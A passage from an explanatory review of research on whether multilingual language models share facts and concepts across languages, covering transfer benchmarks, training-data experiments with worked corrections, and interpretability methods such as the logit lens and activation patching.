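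Large models can already do the easier version of this task, in which the fact is in a document they can read. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one of them in English, and asked about a recent fact that only the non-English article contained. The five larger models, which included GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in that article's language. Asking in English lowered the accuracy of the other three, which have 8 billion parameters, by 12 to 18 percentage points. Large models can evidently understand the question, so when one can't answer from memory, the problem is probably in how it stored or retrieved the fact.

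### Facts from a single Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia, as of July 2023, to find articles that existed in only one. For example, Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, had an article only in the German edition. The researchers had Gemini write a question and answer from each article, then translated both into the other 11 languages. Human annotators checked the results and removed questions about general knowledge, which left 384 questions, each in 12 languages.

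ECLeKTic produces two scores. The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the article's language and in another. The transfer score counts only the questions that the model answers correctly in the article's language, and is the share of those that it also answers correctly in the other language. In the first round of tests, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6%, and GPT-4o had the best transfer score, 67.0%.

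A few weeks later Goldman and Shaham (2025), in Google's own account of *ECLeKTic*, reported a transfer score of 77.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores from June 2026 are hardly better. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, measured 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. (The two teams used different programs to grade the answers, so small differences mean little.)

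The test relies on the assumption that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a subject, the model's training data contains little about it in that language. This is reasonable, but English film sites may well mention Meister. Results also vary widely between languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in Indonesian every question it had answered correctly in German, but it answered correctly in Japanese only 23.5% of those it had answered correctly in Portuguese. On average, 78.6% of facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages, while 59.6% of facts from other languages' articles transferred to Hindi. People write a lot about India in English, which may explain some of that imbalance.

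### Correcting a transfer score

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester trains a model on Finnish texts about 250 people, then asks one multiple-choice question about each. The model reliably answers 200 of them correctly in Finnish. In Portuguese it gets 140 of those 200 right, so its transfer score is 70%.

Some of the 140 are lucky guesses. To estimate how many, the tester gives the Portuguese questions to an identical model that never read the Finnish texts. With four options, blind guessing would get 50 of the 200 right. The untaught model gets 80, because some of the wrong options are implausible, such as a Brazilian birthplace for someone with a Finnish name. Its 40% is the floor. Let f be the floor, o the observed share of right answers and t the share of facts that really crossed. If the model does no better than the floor on facts that did not cross, then

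o = t + (1 − t) × f, which gives t = (o − f) / (1 − f)

Here t is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 50%.

Names that are the same in both languages are another problem. Half of the questions are like "Where was Aino Korhonen born?", where the name and the answer, "Tampere", are the same in Finnish and Portuguese. A model that has only learned that these two strings go together can pick "Tampere" in Portuguese too. The other half are like "What was the job of the woman who kept bees on the town hall roof?", where the two languages share neither the description nor the answer.

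| Questions | Right in Portuguese | Right without the Finnish texts | Estimated share of facts that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with matching names | 85 | 40 | 75% |
| 100 without matching names | 55 | 40 | 25% |
| All 200 | 140 | 80 | 50% |

When matching strings couldn't help, the model recalled only a quarter of the facts in the other language. It may have used concepts to answer the other questions too, but we can't tell, because matching strings could have helped with those.

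Easy facts distort comparisons between models. Suppose that for models A and B, the chance of a right answer in Portuguese is always 0.8 times the chance in Finnish. Both models get easy facts right 90% of the time in Finnish and 72% in Portuguese, and hard facts right 30% of the time in Finnish and 24% in Portuguese. For model A, 50 facts are easy and 150 are hard, while for model B, 150 are easy and 50 are hard. Model A then gets a transfer score of 48% and model B gets 67%, although they transfer facts equally well.

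To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues ask every question ten times in each language and plot the success rate in the second language against the rate in the first. Their Hardness Adjusted Transfer score is the slope of the best-fitting line through zero, which would be 0.8 for both invented models. Among real models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat the smaller gpt-oss-20b on ECLeKTic's transfer score by 61 to 53.5, but both had a slope of about 0.82. So the larger model answered more reliably in the first language but was no better at transferring facts to the second.

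### Deleting Einstein from Persian

Researchers who control the training text know what a model has read and don't have to guess from Wikipedia. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained a small English model (572 million parameters) on about 55 billion word pieces of Persian. They first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. The trained model then had to pick the true version of a Persian sentence from five, four of which were false but plausible.

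Of the facts that the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. That looks like a fair amount of transfer until one subtracts the floor. The original English model, which had read no Persian, picked the right Persian sentence for 26.0% of all 500 facts, and Oji and colleagues treat this as their baseline. But the 39.9% covers only facts that the model knew in English. On the facts that *it* knew in English, the original model scored 27.5%, and this is the floor to compare with. The gain is 12.4 points, and the formula from the worked example gives a transfer of about 17%, or one known fact in six. (The 26.0% belongs with the trained model's score on all 500 facts, which was 32.4%.)

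Learning to read Persian does not seem to have made the model better at guessing in it, so this floor is probably not too low. On facts that the models did not know in English, the trained model got 24.4% right and the original 24.1%. With easier wrong options, the transfer score rose to 49.9%, much as it would in the worked example.

A few other details help to interpret the result:

- With all the Persian sentences left in, the transfer score was 59.7%. Deleting a similar amount of text at random did not lower it.
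- When Oji and colleagues deleted only sentences that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton, the score was 48.9%. The model could probably piece facts together from neighbouring sentences, so removing a fact from training text takes more than removing the sentences that state it.
- Subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text stayed near the floor, while those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46–51%.

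The study also tested facts about figures from Persian history and culture. Hardly any of them transferred between languages, but the model had almost nothing to transfer, since it got only 21% of them right in English, the same as blind guessing.

Deleting every mention of Einstein also deleted the Persian spelling of his name. A reader who has never seen his name in Persian letters has to sound it out before recalling anything about him. Oji and colleagues tried putting the names back in template sentences that contained no facts about the people, but the score fell further, to 35.6%. They suggest that the repeated templates may have taught the model a Persian-only concept of each person with no facts attached, or that so much repetition may have harmed the training.

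### Two copies of English

In September 2026, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by inventing 2,048 facts. One was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on English and Arabic, and mixed in texts that stated each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English and, independently, 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in Arabic. They then fitted a line to the results:

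accuracy in English = a + b₁ × (times stated in English) + b₂ × (times stated in Arabic)

The ratio of b₂ to b₁ measures how much reading a fact in Arabic helps the model answer an English question, compared with reading it in English. If the model stored facts as concepts that both languages could reach, the ratio would be close to 100%. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, the ratio was 1.9%.

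English and Arabic differ in alphabet, grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, and any of these could explain why facts transfer poorly between them. To isolate the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. Language models process text as numbered word pieces, and in the second copy every piece had a new number. The grammar and meanings were identical, yet reading a fact in one copy gave about zero benefit when the model was tested in the other. Neither a larger model nor one that read the same documents in both copies did better.

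The model had learned the same structure twice without connecting the matching words. Engineers can align two such structures afterwards, as they did in the 2018 translation programs, but ordinary training didn't align them here.

A model represents each word piece by a list of numbers. Gaber and colleagues then made a fifth of that list the same for both versions of a word, and sharing rose to 8.6%. When they made half of it the same, sharing rose to 82.7%. When they instead started the two versions with identical lists and let training change them, sharing reached 78.6%, so training had made the lists somewhat different even though nothing in the language required it.

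For real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent before training raised fact sharing from 0.9% to 12.6%, a large improvement that still leaves most of the gap. Separate vocabularies are enough to stop a model from sharing facts between languages, but using a shared vocabulary doesn't reliably let it recall in English what it learned in Arabic.

These are the strongest results in favour of direct mapping so far, because the model clearly knew the facts but kept them tied to one set of forms. However, nothing in the training text connected the two copies of English. Ordinary web text has shared names and mixed-language pages, and removing the mixed-language pages badly damaged translation in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. A person raised on two books that never referred to the same visible thing might not connect them either.

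### Invented people with Polish names

Models that have already been trained on a lot of text in many languages share more between languages. In November 2026, Lasik, Dušek and Lango introduced a benchmark called CLKT in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*. It has 400 invented people, each with a Polish name, a city, and dates of birth and death. They trained existing models further on questions and answers about all 400 people in one language and about half of them in a second language. Then they asked about the other half in the second language. The six language pairs are Polish with Czech, and English with each of the five languages below.

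| Taught in English, asked in | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 46.8% | 26.6% |
| Italian | 46.1% | 27.9% |
| Polish | 27.9% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 16.2% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 7.8% |

Guessing can't explain much of this, since there were 20 cities and well over a hundred birth years to choose from. A more likely explanation is that the names and years are written the same way in both languages. Lasik and colleagues chose Polish names because other languages usually keep them unchanged, and a year looks the same in French as in English. As with the "Aino Korhonen" questions in the worked example, a model can succeed by linking strings, yet even the best model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

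Extra training on Polish text raised Llama's score in Polish from 27.9% to 42.4%, although that text contained nothing about the invented people. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

### The script barrier

A shared script seems to matter more than how closely two languages are related. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analysed five models' answers to ECLeKTic and a similar set of questions. After they allowed for question difficulty and how well each model read each language, a shared script added 12 to 13 percentage points, while a shared language family made no significant difference. This fits how easily German facts transferred to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet. More surprisingly, asking in the fact's original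 language gave no significant advantage over asking in another language with the same script.

*LiveCLKTBench* (2026), a test on recent facts in five languages, reports that transfer depends strongly on how distant the languages are and often works better in one direction than the other. The two findings may partly overlap, because distant languages often have different scripts.

A model might fail when the script changes because it doesn't recognise a name. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched, so unrecognised names are part of the barrier, but apparently a small part. Scores in Lasik and colleagues' test were also far lower in Chinese and Japanese than in French, even though the benchmark's names were meant to stay the same in every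 language.

### Not shared, or not reached?

A model that can't answer in the second language may have stored the fact only with the first language's words, without a shared concept. Or it may have a shared concept that the question doesn't activate. People can have the second problem with names. Someone who has a good idea of who Bèiduōfēn was from reading a Chinese biography may still be unable to answer an English question about Beethoven, because they don't realise that both names refer to the same man.

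Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints:

| Added to the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the article's language | 70.0% |
| The article's title in that language | 75.8% |
| The article's text | 96.0% |

The name of a language doesn't identify who dubs Brad Pitt, though it might make a German name more likely. So the model had probably stored some of these facts but couldn't retrieve them without help.

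The most successful single-attempt method in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) had the model consider where the fact came from, choose a language, work out the answer in it and translate the answer back. This raised scores on ECLeKTic questions by 15 points. Reasoning in the question's own language raised them by only 6 points with the same amount of computation, so the extra thinking doesn't explain most of the improvement. Always working through English raised them by 9. Models scored slightly higher when they chose the language themselves (53.1%) than when they were told which language the article was in (51.0%).

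They also had models try each question separately in every language and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The gain was then more than 44 points. A dozen attempts will include some lucky guesses, so this figure is too high, but the models must have stored many of the facts.

These results show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the fact, but not that the model has stored the fact as a shared concept. A system with separate knowledge in each language would also have to translate the question, answer it and translate the answer back. Separate knowledge makes the gain from English harder to explain, because most of these facts have no English Wikipedia article, though the models may have read them elsewhere in English.

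Diskind and colleagues also found a 16-point gain on facts that Wikipedia covers in the language of the question. So part of the improvement doesn't come from carrying facts over from another language, and may come from a second chance to recall them. Some failures are probably of each kind. Telling them apart for a particular fact would require looking at the model's internal states.

### Do skills cross better than facts?

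Skills do seem to cross better. Bajpai and colleagues also tested school maths problems and multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about academic subjects. For the better group of recent models, the median slope was 0.97 on maths and 0.93 on the academic questions, where 1 would be perfect transfer. They found no similar progress on ECLeKTic. Script mattered only for facts:

| Test | Slope, same script | Slope, different script |
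|---|---|---|
| Facts (ECLeKTic) | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| School maths | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Academic reasoning | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The comparison is slightly biased in favour of skills. A maths problem contains all the numbers the model needs, so solving it is closer to answering from a document than to recalling who dubs Brad Pitt. Arithmetic also appears in text in every major language, so a model that solves a problem in French may have learned the method from French text. Still, a method that works on new numbers in any language is closer to abstraction in the full sense than a remembered name is.

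Games give a more direct test because the same model can play against itself in two languages. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) ran over half a million games with three small models in eight languages. The boards, cards and rules stayed the same, but the models played best on average in English and were usually weak in Hebrew.

In tic-tac-toe, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game), Gemma 4 scored −0.22 in German and +0.25 in English. When it received the game in German but reasoned in English, it scored +0.20, which closes 89% of the gap. It could evidently interpret the German board well enough to play, and most of the deficit arose while it reasoned about its moves. The same switch closed 60% of the gap in another board game. In a simple form of poker, where Chinese was the weakest language and the gap was small, reasoning in French closed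 about half of it.

Skills can depend on facts, as the game of Nim shows. Players take objects from piles, and there is a known winning strategy calculated from the pile sizes. Qwen and Ministral, two of the three models, mentioned this strategy far less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and they also won less. Most of their mentions in those languages came from the few games in which they switched to Latin letters while reasoning. The models knew the strategy but had trouble recalling it in Arabic or Hebrew, as with the facts in ECLeKTic.

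### People remember by language too

Bilingual people also recall some things better in the language they learned them in. In 2000 the psychologists Viorica Marian and Ulric Neisser interviewed people who had grown up speaking Russian and later moved to the United States. The interviewees recalled more events from the Russian-speaking part of their lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from the English-speaking part when interviewed in English. In 2006 Marian and Caitlin Fausey found a similar effect for facts. Spanish–English bilinguals who studied material on subjects such as biology and history remembered it better when they were tested in the same language.

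The language of a question can even change the answer. In a 2007 study by Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya, Mandarin–English bilinguals had to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. They were more likely to say the Statue of Liberty when asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin, and both answers are correct. Ki and colleagues found a less harmless effect in models. When they altered the English article to contradict the other one, the models' answers tended to follow the article in the language of the question.

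Nobody concludes from these studies that bilingual people lack a concept of their own childhood or of the Statue of Liberty. People generally remember better in conditions that resemble the ones they learned in. Divers who learn a list of words under water recall it better there, and language is probably another such condition. Incomplete transfer therefore doesn't rule out concepts in a model either.

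The amount of transfer still matters. The bilingual students recalled less in the other language but still recalled a good deal. Someone with good English who had read a thousand times in Arabic that a company sells silver-plated bicycles could surely say so in English. Gaber and colleagues' small models almost never could. Gemini 3 Flash, with a transfer score of 78%, looks much more like the students, though some of its score will come from guesses, shared names and facts that appeared in its training data in more than one language.

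## Read and swap the internal states of a multilingual model

A model's answers don't show how it arrived at them. Researchers who can run a model on their own machines can also read and overwrite the internal states it computes before answering. Reading is the weaker test, because the model may never use what a state contains, such as the match Shao and colleagues found between sentences and their translations. If overwriting a state predictably changes the answer, the model must have been using what the state contained.

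### Reading a middle layer early

A model chooses its next word from the state h at its last layer. It keeps a list of numbers for every word w in its vocabulary. To get the score s(w), it multiplies that list and h entry by entry and adds up the results. The probability of the word is then

P(w) = e^s(w) / (the sum of e^s(v) over all words v)

States have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this final step to a middle layer and see which word the model would have written if it had stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the "logit lens", in 2020.

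*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt contained no English. It listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" (flower) without a translation. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nothing recognisable in the first 40. The English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The same thing happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

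### English, or something near English?

Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 hold concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned them mostly from English text. Alternatively, the model may use two direct mappings in a row, translating "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese, much as a beginner in Spanish gets from "burro" to its meaning by way of "donkey".

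An example with invented numbers shows how the lens could display English when the state contains none. Suppose a middle-layer state consists only of the concept FLOWER, with a strength of 10. The list for the English word "flower" has a 1 for that concept, and the list for the Chinese word has 0.8. Multiplying each by the strength gives scores of 10 and 8. If these are the only two candidates, the lens gives the English word a probability of e^10 / (e^10 + e^8), or 88%.

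Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the states align with the lists for words in general. On a scale where an average word's own list scores 100%, the states scored about 20% up to layer 70 and rose to about 30% as the Chinese word took over. Most of a middle-layer state therefore does not directly affect the next word. That part might hold a concept, but it might also hold grammar or the task instructions.

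Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their main decisions in English or something very close to it. They had four newer models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but small words such as "du" did not appear in English first. For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first ranged from 41% in Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2.

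Schut and colleagues also pushed the models towards particular topics by adding a "steering vector" to their states. To make one for love, a researcher subtracts the state for "hate" from the state for "love". Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that if the space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well. But a model that works best in English will probably represent English sentences most accurately, so the English vectors may just be better measurements of a direction that all the languages share.

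Another of their experiments supports the idea that languages share internal representations. They blended the model's internal state for "the capital of Canada" with its state for the same phrase in Dutch. The model still answered correctly about as often as before, and the blend mainly affected which language it answered in.

Models trained on a different mix of languages behave differently. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with a lot of Japanese in their training text went through Japanese as well as English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found no English stage in mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mix of languages.

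The same study has evidence that models don't compose an English translation first. When Llama 3 translated the German for "the red apple" into French, which puts the noun first ("la pomme rouge"), the lens showed "apple" before "red", the reverse of English order. So at most, the model was choosing English words one at a time, in French order.

### Three readings of the same states

The answer also depends on how one reads the state. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three methods on the same states, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

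- The plain logit lens gave a lot of probability to English, even when neither the prompt nor the answer was in English.
- The "tuned lens", which learns a correction for each layer, mostly favoured the languages of the task.
- The last method ignored words and compared each state with typical states for text in each language. It also gave English much less weight than the plain lens did.

Each of these methods can bias the result. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it could hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The comparison with typical states is built from text in each language, so it tends to detect the language the model is reading. The plain lens reads middle layers as if they used the same code as the last one. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) therefore treats the plain lens's readings as a sign of what can be decoded,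 not as direct evidence of cause.

For models trained mostly on English, I think the better explanation is a shared space that lies nearer to English. It explains the word order, the blended capitals, and why the English stage weakens as the training text becomes more varied. But Bayazit and colleagues didn't change any states, and reading alone can't show which of these signals the model relies on.

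### Features that several languages share

A state usually contains several kinds of information at once. To try to separate them, researchers train a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each state from a small selection of thousands of possible components, called "features". They infer what each feature represents from the text that activates it. If the same feature responds to plural nouns in English, Turkish and Arabic, the model may use one representation of plurality for all three.

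Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found features of this kind for number, gender and tense in Llama 3 and Aya-23. Changing the features could alter the grammar of a translation, so the model was using them. This is evidence of abstraction from wording only in grammar, because a system can handle plurals consistently in many languages without representing what the nouns mean.

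In a test reported in March 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced how features inside the model affected one another. In each language, features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped turn largeness into "large", "grand" or the Chinese word.

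The researchers then replaced the feature for "opposite" with one for "synonym", and the model gave a word for "little" in the language of the prompt. When they instead replaced "small" with "hot", it gave a word for "cold".

This is better evidence than translation alone, because the model did something with the content besides restating it. The same change worked in all three languages, which it wouldn't have if the model had learned a separate list of opposites for each. However, the tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, which misses part of the computation. English also had more direct links to the output than the other languages, which fits a shared space that lies nearer to English.

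### Swapping BOOK into a prompt about lemons

Activation patching doesn't require anyone to identify features first. The researcher takes a whole state from one run of the model, puts it into another run and sees what changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to word translation in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers. (They write concepts in capitals, so BOOK is what "book", "Buch" and "libro" have in common.) To test layer 14, for example, the procedure is:

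1. Give the model a "book prompt", with five German words and their Italian translations, followed by "Buch" and a quotation mark where the Italian answer should start. Save the state at that quotation mark after layer 14.
2. Give the model a "lemon prompt", with five French words and their Chinese translations, followed by "citron" and a quotation mark.
3. When the lemon run has finished layer 14, overwrite the state at its last quotation mark with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
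4. Record whether the answer means book or lemon, and whether it is in Italian or Chinese.

Dumas and colleagues did this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts with different words.

| Layer of the swapped state | Most probable answer | What the book prompt supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Lemon, in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | Lemon, in Italian ("limone") | The output language |
| 17–31 | Book, in Italian ("libro") | The output language and the concept |

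Up to layer 11, the state at the quotation mark contains neither the output language nor the word's meaning, so swapping it doesn't change the answer. By layer 12 it contains the instruction to answer in Italian, and about five layers later it also contains the meaning. The most informative answer is "limone", which neither prompt asks for. The model combined the concept of a lemon from one prompt with Italian from the other, so it must be possible to change the language while keeping the concept.

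Dumas and colleagues swapped states at a different place to change the concept and keep the language. They overwrote the state at the end of the word "citron" with the state from the end of "Buch", from a chosen layer onward. When the swap started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for book.

### Why average over languages?

Someone who favours direct mapping can still explain that result. The model may have a code for the German word "Buch" and a learned link from German to Chinese. The swap would then supply a German word, and the link would convert it to Chinese.

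Averaging is a way to test this. Dumas and colleagues took the states for BOOK from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them and put the average into the lemon prompt. If a state is the sum of a concept and a language, then

state for "Buch" = BOOK + German

average state = BOOK + (German + Dutch + Chinese + Spanish + Russian) / 5

If the model represents a concept the same way in every language, averaging its internal states across languages should preserve the concept and blur the differences between the languages. If the model instead has a separate code for the word in each language, the average should be useless, just as the average of five people's phone numbers won't reach any of them.

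The averaged state worked, and the model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with it than with a state from a single language. Averaging over five sets of example words in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the gain came from mixing languages. The results were similar in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya-23.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the five averaged languages included Chinese, the language of the answer, so the average included a state for the word the model had to produce. Second, five separate codes might remain in the average as five weaker signals, each with its own link to the Chinese word. It would be surprising if five weakened signals worked better than one at full strength, but it is possible.

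In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues used the averaged states in a different task. They gave the model a prompt that paired words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and replaced the state at the last word with the averaged state for a concept. The model then wrote a definition of that concept. In an automatic comparison with dictionary definitions, the results scored at least as high as the definitions the model wrote when given the word itself. The states worked even when they came from translation prompts. A link between words in two languages doesn't supply a definition, so the model evidently uses the same state for more than translating. Abstraction in the full sense requires this, though the experiment showed it only for simple things that people can picture.

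### What manual checks showed

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, removed the first weakness. They never took states from a language that appeared in the prompt they were changing, and they left out English. For instance, they could use Spanish, Polish and Chinese states for MILL to change an Estonian-to-French prompt about a skirt, then check whether the model wrote "moulin". They tested 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

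For most language pairs, even early in training, the model produced the right word at least as often from averaged states as when it translated that word normally. Körner and colleagues also tried states from a prompt in which the model only copied English words. For answers in Russian or Chinese, these states did no better than the average of the other languages, and sometimes did worse. If English words were the intermediate step, the English states should have done better.

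Native speakers then read the outputs, and found that some of the apparent improvement had nothing to do with better translation:

- The French "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado. The model normally translated it as "avocado", but the dataset expected "attorney", which it wrote after the swap.
- The Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Both are correct.
- The model normally copied the French "tour" into English unchanged. After the swap it wrote "tower".

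Averaging favours whichever sense the words in different languages share, and it removes the spelling that the model would otherwise copy. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging improves translation, which may be partly because it helps with ambiguous words. The argument for a shared concept only requires translation to keep working with the average, not to improve.

The mistakes after a swap were more often close in meaning than completely wrong. The model wrote "dress" for "skirt" and "drink" for "liquor", like the learner who says "caballo" for "donkey". A lookup that failed at random would produce fewer near misses.

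Parallel text may help to build these shared states. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) trained models on English documents and one-sentence summaries translated into another language. Each summary was either placed directly before its document or kept as a separate document. They then took the state for a Japanese word from a copying prompt and swapped it into a Japanese-to-English translation prompt. The model trained on joined summaries gave the right English word 59% of the time, compared with 37% for the model trained on separate ones.

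Wang and colleagues interpret this as better alignment of concepts. But they didn't average over languages, and a direct link from Japanese words to English ones would also pass their test. The result shows that putting related texts side by side strengthens the connection between two languages, but not what kind of connection it is.

### A few components for language and equivalence

The swaps described so far replace everything the model has computed at one position. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts that matter by examining attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A model like the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has hundreds.

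They gave the models prompts with five example translations, which they spoiled in one of two ways. They either translated the examples into a mixture of languages, so the output language was no longer clear, or paired the source sentences with random sentences in the right language, so the examples no longer showed that the two sides should mean the same. They then restored one head at a time to what it had computed with good examples, and measured how far the correct translation recovered.

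Fewer than 1% of heads made much difference, and the heads that mattered were mostly different for the two kinds of spoiled prompt. When Lasnier and colleagues added the usual output of about 1% of heads of each kind, Gemma 3 translated sentences even though the prompt contained no instruction and named no language. When they switched off the language heads during translation from English, the model mixed several languages in one sentence. Translations into English stayed in English, but they got much worse without the equivalence heads.

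An equivalence signal from one language pair could also make the model translate between two other languages, except for languages it barely knew, such as Wolof. This is evidence against a version of direct mapping in which every pair has separate machinery. However, the added signals were averages over many sentences, so they act like an instruction to "write something with the same meaning" and contain nothing about what any particular sentence means. Lasnier and colleagues have located part of the translation procedure, which could operate on concepts or on links between words.

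### Whole sentences and a shuffled control

Qian and Scherrer's *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) is the most careful study of whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 might translate a sentence into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. Qian and Scherrer then copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time.

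A swapped-in state might improve a translation only because it carries a general signal, such as "write in English", that would help with any sentence. To test this, Qian and Scherrer repeated each swap with a state from a *different* sentence that the model had translated well. If this shuffled state works equally well, the benefit does not depend on the sentence's content. They also tried an average of the states from all the successfully translated sentences.

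In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, they found the following:

| Layer | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Up to 14 | Almost none |
| 15–16 | The output switches to English, whichever sentence the state came from |
| 17 | A state from the same sentence improves the translation, and one from another sentence makes it worse |
| 22–24 | Some answers switch to a particular language other than English |

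When both translation directions had the same target language, so that only the content could improve, the matching state at layer 17 raised the chrF++ score, the measure used in the Kalamang experiments, by 1.8 points. The shuffled state lowered it by 2.4 points. The gain is small, but changing one state at one position can't fix a whole translation.

Layer 17 also mattered in a reading test with four possible answers. Swapping in the matching state gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while swapping in the shuffled state gave close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qian and Scherrer treat this as a second demonstration that content arrives at layer 17. But the model had to answer with a letter, so the state may have carried only that letter, such as "B", and not the content behind it. The translation result is therefore better evidence about content, even though its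 numbers are less striking.

Two larger models showed the same order of events, although in Llama 3.1 the English switch was gradual and depended slightly on the sentence. In Gemma, Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce the English switch by changing any set of features they identified, but swapping whole states worked easily. Studies of features alone may therefore miss signals that matter.

### Does language really come before content?

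The studies appear to disagree about the order. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language is in place before the concept. *Separating Syntax from Language* added an earlier stage for word order. While Llama 3 was translating "green car" from English into French, the researchers swapped in states from an English-to-Dutch prompt about a red chair. French puts "voiture" (car) first, while Dutch starts with the adjective. From layer 14 the model wrote "verte", the French for green, so it had taken on Dutch word order but kept the French language and the green car. It switched to Dutch at layer 17 and to the red chair at layer 19. The order was the same in eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence type, though the effect on word order alone was usually modest.

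In Llama 3.1, a close relative, Qian and Scherrer place the content at layer 14 and the final choice of language at layer 24. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because their late stage comes from hard choices, such as between Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk or between Ukrainian and Russian. In Gemma, swapping a state switched the language in at most about a tenth of such cases. For widely used languages in the Latin alphabet, the switch came early, at about the same layers as the switch to English. A model may select an easy language early and make finer distinctions later. A different task can also reverse the order. According to Dumas and colleagues, Fierro and colleagues found that the content came before the language when models recalled facts.

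For judging abstraction, the separation between language and content matters more than their exact order. In all these studies, researchers could change the language without changing the content, and Dumas and colleagues could also do the reverse. The account of concept-mediated translation predicts this, whereas a model with links tied to particular wordings in particular languages would not behave this way.

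### A test to tell a concept from a pivot word

Most of the direct evidence about content comes from single nouns, usually for ordinary things like books and lemons. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. None of these studies swapped states between registers, so they don't show whether a contract and a version of it written for a six-year-old lead to the same state. Nearly all the models are open and far smaller than the leading ones, and each swap was made within one model rather than between two trained separately.

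A more basic problem is that a state that works in every language could still be a code for a word. If the model turns "Buch", "libro" and the Chinese word for book into a code for the English word "book", then averaging, swapping and reading would all give much the same results as if the state stood for the concept. The case of "avocat" doesn't rule this out, because English has different words for lawyers and avocados.

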